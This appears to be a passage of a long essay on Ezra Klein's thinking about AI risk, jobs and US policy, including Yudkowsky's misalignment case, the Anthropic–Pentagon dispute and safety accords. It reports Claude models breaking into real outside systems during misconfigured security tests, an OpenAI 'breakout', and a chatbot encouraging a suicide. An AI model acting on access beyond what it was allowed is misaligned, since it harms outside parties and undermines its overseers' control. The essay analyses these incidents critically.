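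None of this is much evidence about AI that can do the whole job. Spreadsheets made arithmetic easier and led to more accountants because they couldn't do the rest of an accountant's work. The economist Anton Korinek, whom Fortune (2026) quotes in response to the optimists, thinks that if the labs succeed in building AGI, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". Klein thinks AGI is near, so he needs an answer to Korinek, and the example of baristas is only a partial one.

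Klein ends the column with a worry about both jobs and companions. If Imas is right, the ability to relate to other people will become more valuable just as young people are losing it. Klein noted that young people spent about 12 hours a week with friends in 2003 and about five in 2024. Chatbots can't have caused much of that decline, since hardly anyone used one before the end of 2022, but they could easily make it worse.

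### Yudkowsky's case

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks AI will kill everyone unless people stop building it. By Klein's account, he puts the chance at 98 or 99%. He and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and Klein interviewed him in October 2025.

Yudkowsky's argument starts from how developers make AI systems. They adjust an enormous number of numerical settings until the system scores well in training, rather than writing down its goals, and nobody can tell from those settings what goals it has acquired. Soares makes the same point in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), where he describes AIs as "grown" and not "crafted", so that helpful behavior may hide drives that nobody intended. With Klein, Yudkowsky cited a boy who killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to, though nobody had programmed it to do that. Klein would treat this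 as a child safety case, but Yudkowsky thinks it shows that the makers don't control what they make.

Yudkowsky often compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, and it produced people who love ice cream, which didn't exist then and doesn't serve that purpose now. Training may similarly produce an AI whose wants match ours in the laboratory but differ once it has new options. He expects training to go worse than evolution did, because he thinks the method that adjusts an AI's settings is less precise than natural selection.

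Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputes the comparison in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Evolution couldn't select against a taste for ice cream, because ice cream didn't exist when our ancestors evolved, but developers can see an AI misbehave and train it not to. Modern systems also learn about human values directly from their training data, whereas our ancestors had no way to learn what evolution was selecting for. This is a good reply, and it makes a gross mismatch less likely. It doesn't remove the problem, because developers can only correct behaviour they notice, and an AI that understands human values doesn't necessarily share them.

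Klein asked Yudkowsky why he thought misalignment was so likely to be catastrophic. Yudkowsky answered that the AI gets what it most wants, and that "is not us living happily ever after. So we're dead." In his view, the AI needn't hate anyone, and people would die as a side effect, as with the paper clip maximizer.

That answers the objection that a slightly misaligned AI would do only slight harm. If the AI is strong enough to remake the world as it likes, small differences between its wishes and ours could kill us. But this answer depends on the AI being that strong, which Klein disputed two months later when he talked about friction. So the two men mostly disagree about how powerful AI would be, and Klein could accept everything Yudkowsky says about its goals and still expect us to have decades to notice and respond.

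They are much closer on economics. HOLO's *Early AI Doomer Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Still Sounding the Alarm* (2025) quotes him telling Klein that nobody invests $500 billion in data centres to sell $20 subscriptions. The companies want to sell employers $2,000 subscriptions, which are worth buying if the AI costs less than a worker's wages.

### Does practice on small harms help with large ones?

Klein wants society to start with problems it already has. He told The Last Invention that nobody starts at the gym by trying for the world deadlift record, and that for now we aren't even lifting hand weights. He doesn't see how we would manage extinction risk if we can't keep unregulated companion bots away from seven-year-olds.

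Some of this practice would probably carry over. A government that tests companion bots needs staff who understand AI and the power to demand information from companies, and it would need both in a worse emergency. Other parts wouldn't carry over, such as checking users' ages, which doesn't teach anyone how to tell whether a powerful system is hiding its goals.

The argument also depends on having time. Klein recognised this when he called the slow handover a path to virtually all the risks "unless you believe in fast takeoff". In a fast takeoff, a country that had just agreed its rules on chatbots for teenagers would be no better placed than one that hadn't. The labs might not help either. In notes to an interview with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Robert Wiblin writes that the labs plan to turn AI labour towards safety at that point, but that none has committed to a particular share, and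 that the pressure to compete "could be irresistible".

By 2026 a fast takeoff was harder to dismiss. Pethokoukis (2026) judged in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?* that there was real evidence of AI improving itself, but also real bottlenecks. If Klein gives a fast takeoff even a 5% chance, near-term practice would not be enough. Some work would have to address that case directly, and that work would have to come first.

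Even a slow takeoff poses a problem. Klein observed that people stop being afraid of AI as they get used to it. Decades of gradual handover would give society plenty of practice, but people would also have time to stop minding the handover.

### Robinson, Marshall and the intrusions of 2026

David Robinson, who led the team that wrote OpenAI's safety documentation, objected to learning as you go for a different reason. He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic, writing that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that this method guarantees periodic failures, which get bigger as the systems do. He was criticising a company, but Klein's plan for society is also to try things and correct them, which works only while the failures stay small enough to learn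 from.

Robinson talked to Klein a few days later. The question in the title of the Times video is whether we even want the AI bet to pay off. Investors usually worry that it won't, but Klein is asking whether success would be good for everyone else. On Yudkowsky's account of the $2,000 subscriptions, if the bet pays off, employers will have replaced a lot of staff. The question also fits what Klein has said since 2023 about whom the machines will serve.

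Josh Marshall gives the fullest account of the interview in *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026), published on Talking Points Memo, the political site he founded. Marshall writes that Robinson joined OpenAI in 2023 sceptical of both the boosters and the doomers, but after three years there could no longer be sure that the warnings of catastrophe were wrong. His change of mind is more persuasive because it is modest.

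Robinson wants rules like those for nuclear power or aviation, which put safety first because a failure can do so much harm. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes him asking for "layers of redundancy", so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Constantin reports that OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems and improving its monitoring. Klein may find the nuclear model awkward, because he told The Last Invention that nuclear energy was "way overregulated". But he blamed this on rules written in fright after accidents, so he could still support strict rules written beforehand. A more basic difficulty with the model is that engineers know in some detail how a reactor fails, but nobody knows this about a large AI model.

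Marshall found the interview edifying and Robinson's proposal "eminently reasonable", but he wrote that it's hard to work somewhere for three years without absorbing its assumptions. He thought he heard some of that when Robinson and Klein discussed "intelligence" and "rogue behavior". He also doubts that the idea of alignment makes sense at all. His suspicion about absorbed assumptions has some force against Klein, who lived among AI people in the Bay Area and has called himself very influenced by effective altruism. It has less force against Robinson's main charge, that OpenAI is careless, because that charge doesn't suit OpenAI the way the belief that AI is tremendously powerful does.

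Marshall added that if labs behave recklessly, the policy response is much the same whether the danger lies in the technology or in sloppy people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes incidents that involved both. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

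The incidents are evidence that training gives imperfect control, but they provide very little evidence about whether the result would be fatal. Yudkowsky can say that Anthropic tried to train careful models and got models that put finishing the task ahead of being careful. The misconfigured test is also a little like ice cream, a situation that the training presumably didn't cover. But the models were doing what people had asked them to do, though in the wrong place, and showed no sign of a hidden goal.

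The intrusions also challenge Klein's view. Nobody handed those outside systems over to Claude one sensible decision at a time, and Claude evidently met less friction on the internet than people meet when building a power line. But people found the intrusions and Anthropic published them, which is roughly how his gradual approach is supposed to work. OpenAI had a breakout of its own that summer, which Wright and Krueger discussed in the NonZero Newsletter as a warning shot, and society can learn from such incidents as long as they keep happening before a more serious one.

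None of this seems to have changed Klein's mind about takeoff. In 2023 he thought a modest takeoff more likely than a vertical one, and in December 2025 he rejected the fast version "at the moment" and said he kept his views on AI "soft and fluid". He raised recursive self-improvement with Clark in February 2026, and in May he still thought full automation of the economy unlikely. In October he interviewed both Robinson, who had come to take the catastrophic warnings seriously, and Narayanan, who expects decades of slow change. He was evidently still listening to both sides, but he hadn't said publicly that he expected a fast takeoff.

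## Why Klein thinks government is unprepared, and what he wants it to do

Klein complains that even the officials who expect AGI soon can't say what they would do about it. He made this complaint to Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, in the March 2025 episode that began with Klein's forecast. Buchanan's job was a sign of progress, since Klein had said in 2021 that nobody in the executive branch had a job dedicated to AI.

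### What Biden's White House built

Much of what Buchanan described in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* concerned China. In October 2022 the administration began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. Buchanan wanted the controls to give the United States a lead, which it could use to work on safety and on coordination, perhaps even with China. Klein thought that cutting off the chips for the era's central technology was "pretty damn antagonistic" and might make China compete harder. Buchanan replied that refusing to sell your best technology isn't a declaration of war, and that he had flown to Geneva to discuss AI safety with Chinese officials. He also pointed to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap, capable models had just alarmed investors. Its chief executive had said that he lacked advanced chips more than money or talent, which is good evidence that the controls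 had some effect.

The administration asked much less of American companies. It set up the AI Safety Institute to study cyber, biological and accident risks, but labs took part voluntarily. The nearest thing to regulation required the top few labs to share the results of their safety tests, which some chief executives estimated took one day of an employee's work. By the time of the interview, Trump had repealed Biden's main executive order on AI, but two others survived. One covered the use of AI in national security, including what agencies must not do with it, and the other was meant to speed up the building of data centres and power plants.

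Buchanan had almost nothing to offer on jobs, and he kept saying that he wasn't a labour economist. Klein asked what the government should do if new firms appeared in which one person oversaw seven AI systems, and unemployment among marketing graduates tripled while most other people were fine. Buchanan said that any serious answer needed Congress, which wasn't going to act, so the White House had treated it as more of an intellectual exercise. Klein replied that "policies begin as intellectual exercises" and asked whether the White House had at least got Claude to write up some options. It hadn't, because the government was still working out how it could use AI, which Klein called "slightly damning".

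He then described a conversation he kept having, in which someone tells him that perhaps the most transformative technology in history will arrive within two or three years. When he asks what we should do, "things get a little hazy". He wondered whether the fight between safety advocates and accelerationists was about anything if everything the government had done, apart from some sharing of test data, was voluntary.

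Buchanan argued that you can see where a trend is heading without having a 14-point plan for 2027. He said chip controls made sense early because they gained time, and the Safety Institute would give his successors something to work with. This is a reasonable defence of caution about regulation, since a bad rule can be hard to remove. It doesn't justify failing to plan for job losses, because officials could write down some options for unemployment insurance without committing anyone to them.

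### Two opposite criticisms

*Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, an Understanding AI article by a former employee of Klein's, also addressed the question of what it would mean for policymakers to take AGI seriously. Other critics thought they knew the answer, but they disagreed completely.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry's power, thinks that talk of AGI is part of the problem. Its report *Artificial Power* cites Klein's episode and argues that the supposed race to AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI harms people. It says that Biden and Trump both took the industry's side, using investment, executive power and a lack of regulation to help American companies win. It also complains that AGI is now used to justify anything, including taking the government apart so that AI can rebuild it. Klein had raised that last idea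 with Buchanan, saying he was hearing it from people in Washington. He didn't believe that it explained what Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, was doing, though he agreed that the government was too slow to modernise.

Commenters on an online forum about AI risk thought the response was absurdly weak. One pointed out that the labs openly say they are building something that will upend the balance of power, and argued that a government that believed them would nationalise the labs or ban the work. The commenter doubted that AGI was near, but thought even a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2028 justified decisive action.

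AI Now's criticism fits Buchanan's White House better than it fits Klein, who also wants to start with present harms. The forum's criticism is harder for him to answer, because he believes the forecast but has never proposed anything on the scale it seems to require. His reasons for not doing so are mostly about what is politically possible.

### Ideas on the shelf

Klein first set out what he wanted from regulation in an April 2023 column, *The Surprising Thing A.I. Engineers Will Tell You if You Let Them*. AI engineers told him they wanted to be regulated, even if it slowed them down, because competition was forcing them to cut corners. Klein wanted rules on whether anyone can explain what a system is doing, security, testing, liability and how human a system may seem. He also asked whether people should be able to opt out of AI systems, and when opting out would amount to leaving society.

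Three months later, Klein told 80,000 Hours that "we're going to slow you down" was a losing slogan, and that the way to slow AI was to force it to be better. Congress could, for example, forbid companies to release certain systems until they could explain how the systems reach their answers. Klein thought supporters could win that fight, but he admitted that such a rule might make the leading systems of the day illegal, because nobody knew how to comply. In effect, the rule would be a pause presented in a more popular way, and the companies would surely have recognized it as one.

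His proposal on liability was more practical. He wanted AI developers to be liable for harms they could reasonably have predicted or tested for. Similarly, a microwave's manufacturer isn't responsible if you hit someone with it, but is responsible if it explodes when a four-year-old pounds on the buttons. Under this standard, a lab that released a model despite internal emails warning that it wasn't ready would be in trouble in court.

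He was more doubtful about other popular ideas. He thought independent audits were good in theory, but he had talked to some of the auditors and wasn't convinced that anyone understood the models well enough to audit them, so he worried about "audit-washing". Government licences for training large models would suit Google and Microsoft, which have the lawyers to get them. An international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities would need some way to enforce its decisions, and he asked whether anyone would bomb Brazil if it wanted its own powerful AI.

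Klein expected laws to follow a crisis. Political scientists call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, in which nothing happens for years until something goes wrong and Congress acts quickly, using whatever ideas are available. He guessed that the crisis would be fairly banal, such as a death, an infrastructure failure or a huge scam. Reformers therefore needed "ideas on the shelf", worked out in detail, from people congressional staff already knew and trusted. On most issues, he said, about seven people matter. He had seen a cryptocurrency group with perhaps a dozen staff suddenly become important because it was already in Washington when Congress took up the subject.

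The advice is good, and it explains his irritation with Buchanan, to whom he repeated the phrase about the shelf two years later. But he acknowledged that it has a limit, because policy is "a lagging field" and policymakers could do almost nothing but hope if AI improved very rapidly.

### Preparing the government itself

Three days after the Buchanan episode came out, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Klein on Conversations with Tyler how the federal government should prepare for AGI, and suggested laying people off. Cowen argued that AI companies can be tiny. The image generator Midjourney had eight people at the peak of its innovation, so parts of the government could presumably run on a few people directing AIs. He said that removing fifty years of accumulated rules would cause disruption, and that later administrations could rehire where necessary.

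Klein wanted to decide first what the AI was for. In drug development, he expected it to produce many more promising molecules within five to ten years. Regulators would then have more drugs to assess, and the testing delays he had raised with Amodei would matter more. Some offices could shrink, but others would have to grow. He had a similar worry about fraud, because AI was about to make scams easier and the administration was firing people who got money back for victims.

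He agreed with Cowen more than one might expect. He called the civil service rules archaic and wanted managers to be able to hire, fire and reorganise much more freely. He even hoped that a future administration would learn from DOGE that many supposedly fixed rules were only habits. But he wanted to see an AI that could do the work before anyone fired the people doing it. That order seems right, since an agency that has lost its experts can't tell whether the AI is doing their work properly.

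### Fast, safe and "ours"

By December 2025 Klein had his own list of policies, which he described to The Last Invention in an interview transcribed by StationLM. It covered three areas: testing and visibility, children, and work. He wanted government to test new systems for dangerous capabilities and check whether labs were secure against Chinese spies, so that society at least knew what was going on. Companies would have to verify users' ages and meet strict standards before minors could use their products.

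In the third area, Klein predicted job losses and AI interviewers, but he didn't say what the government should do about them. He thought there was too much uncertainty for anyone to have "the one true policy agenda" ready. Buchanan had told him something very similar in March.

He also doubted that anyone would act on what the tests found. In his view, policymakers want AI to be fast, safe and "ours" but always put "ours" first. If a test revealed a serious danger, that would be a reason to slow down, but officials would reply that China wasn't slowing down.

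The diagnosis explains a lot about both administrations, but in the same interview Klein gave an example of a chipmaker's sales taking priority over "ours". The Trump administration had started selling advanced chips to China. This surprised Klein, who had thought that holding China back was the one thing the administration believed in. He put the decision down to how easily corporate leaders sway Trump.

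The host also raised the view of Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and Trump adviser, that fear will stifle AI as it stifled nuclear power. In Andreessen's account, Richard Nixon planned to have many civilian reactors built by 1980, but the political system blocked the plan with regulations that made new plants almost impossible. Klein blamed the overregulation on the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. He said people frightened by a disaster don't do a careful cost-benefit analysis, so developing AI without restraint is the quickest way to get it shut down.

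The timing slightly supports Andreessen's argument. Three Mile Island happened in 1979, after much of the regulation he complains about. Japan also had nuclear regulators before Fukushima, but the public still turned against nuclear power after the accident, even though it killed very few people. Having rules in advance isn't enough unless they prevent the accident, and nobody yet knows which rules would do that for AI.

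### When the state is the danger

Before March 2026, Klein had mostly asked the government to do more. That month he interviewed Dean Ball about what the government might do with AI once it had the technology. Ball had been the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but he was furious about the administration's treatment of Anthropic.

The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (2026) traces the dispute between the company and the Pentagon to a 2024 agreement. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for classified work, except for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Trump administration expanded the contract in 2025 and kept both exceptions. It then decided that a supplier shouldn't set such terms, and talks collapsed over whether Claude could analyse commercial data about Americans in bulk. Pete Hegseth, the defence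 secretary, cancelled the contract and said he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label previously used only against foreign companies such as Huawei.

Ball explained why the data clause mattered. If an agency hacks your phone, that is legally surveillance, but buying your location history from a data broker may not be. Until recently this made little practical difference because nobody had time to read all the data. One intelligence agency estimated that it would need eight million analysts to process what it collected, but AI can do that work. Klein concluded that people owe some of their freedom to the government's incompetence, and that AI can remove this protection without Congress changing the law.

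He therefore suggested that the government should be much slower to use AI on its citizens than companies are to use it in business. Ball, who usually distrusts regulation, agreed. This complicates Klein's complaint that the state is too slow, because he wants it to adopt AI quickly for approving drugs but slowly for watching people, and the same agencies, budgets and models may serve both purposes.

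Klein also gave the best argument he had heard for the Pentagon's side. Claude makes judgements, and a model trained to value democracy might refuse to help a government that it judged undemocratic. He pointed out that a Democratic president in 2029 could have the same worry about Musk's xAI. Ball accepted that a government may refuse to buy a model it doesn't trust, but he objected to destroying the company. He thought that doing so violated the First Amendment, because deciding a model's values is a form of speech.

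The courts have since split. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

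The damage has been smaller than Hegseth threatened. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports Ball's understanding that the designation covers only work for the Pentagon, and that the National Security Agency has kept its Anthropic contract and reportedly respects both exceptions. Ball now works for OpenAI, which took over the Pentagon's business, but he made his criticisms before joining.

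### A public agenda for AI

In his column of 31 May 2026, *We Have to Take the Future of A.I. Into Our Own Hands*, Klein wrote that policy had so far "focused on preventing harms to the public", and that he wanted to ask what AI could do for the public. He had raised the question in 2023, when he told 80,000 Hours that the market would produce endless chatbots and too few scientific tools, because chatbots made money. This time he proposed a programme, which New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI [Ezra Klein]* (2026) sets out in a summary written by Claude.

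It has five parts. The public would control an AI model nearly as good as the best that companies have. Universities and public agencies would get subsidised computing power. The government would guarantee a market for AI tools that solve public problems, much as it promised to buy Covid vaccines before anyone knew which would work. AI would help people find their way through government services. Public money would pay for new datasets.

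The case for the datasets is the strongest. AI learned to predict protein structures because researchers had been depositing known structures in the Protein Data Bank, which has been publicly funded since the 1970s. Such data are fairly cheap and useful whoever builds the best model. The case for subsidised computing is also good. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) estimated that companies had over 1,000 times as much computing power as universities, and that no university in the world could build a leading model.

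A public model is harder to defend. Klein argued in 2023 that a rich country could afford one but would struggle to hire the engineers, and Ball told him that governments probably wouldn't build AI well. The larger problem, raised by the Anthropic dispute, is that a government that owned a leading model wouldn't need to negotiate with a supplier about surveillance. Klein could answer that an independent public body should run the model, with legal limits on what the security agencies may do, but Congress would have to write those limits first.

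The agenda may also take longer than it sounds. One of Klein's examples was a new drug for pulmonary fibrosis, presumably rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine found with AI. The company dosed the first patient in its final-stage trial in September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three or four years if all goes well. Klein had warned Cowen about this bottleneck, but none of the agenda's five parts does much about it. None of them is about people who lose their jobs either.

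### The government's response in autumn 2026

In September 2026 the heads of the labs started saying in public what engineers had told Klein in 2023. *AI leaders call for a slowdown* (Foster, 2026) describes an essay in which Amodei argued that AI was advancing at an unsafe pace, and a week in which leading AI companies demanded regulation. Some suspicion is reasonable, since big companies can afford to comply with rules that small ones can't, as Klein pointed out about licences. But Amodei was also asking for limits on his own company's main business.

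The White House responded with voluntary commitments. The companies signed an accord with Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

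This goes further than anything Buchanan described, because outsiders will look inside the companies, and it came from an administration that began by scrapping Biden's order. It also suggests that officials can move in months when they want to. But Klein's charge that government is unprepared still mostly holds. In 2025 he complained to Buchanan that everything was voluntary, and this is voluntary too.

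The government is also learning more about new models, but it may not tell the public. Ball says an executive order on cybersecurity created a voluntary programme of 30-day testing before release. The intelligence agencies will mainly run it, he says, and its details will be classified. Klein had wanted testing so that society would know what was going on, but this programme would inform the National Security Agency and might leave the public unaware that a model even existed.

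A simpler problem is the accord's timetable, which requires the companies to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the auditors could start work without knowing what to check. If the standards turn out to be weak, the companies can still say they passed an audit, which is what Klein meant by audit-washing.
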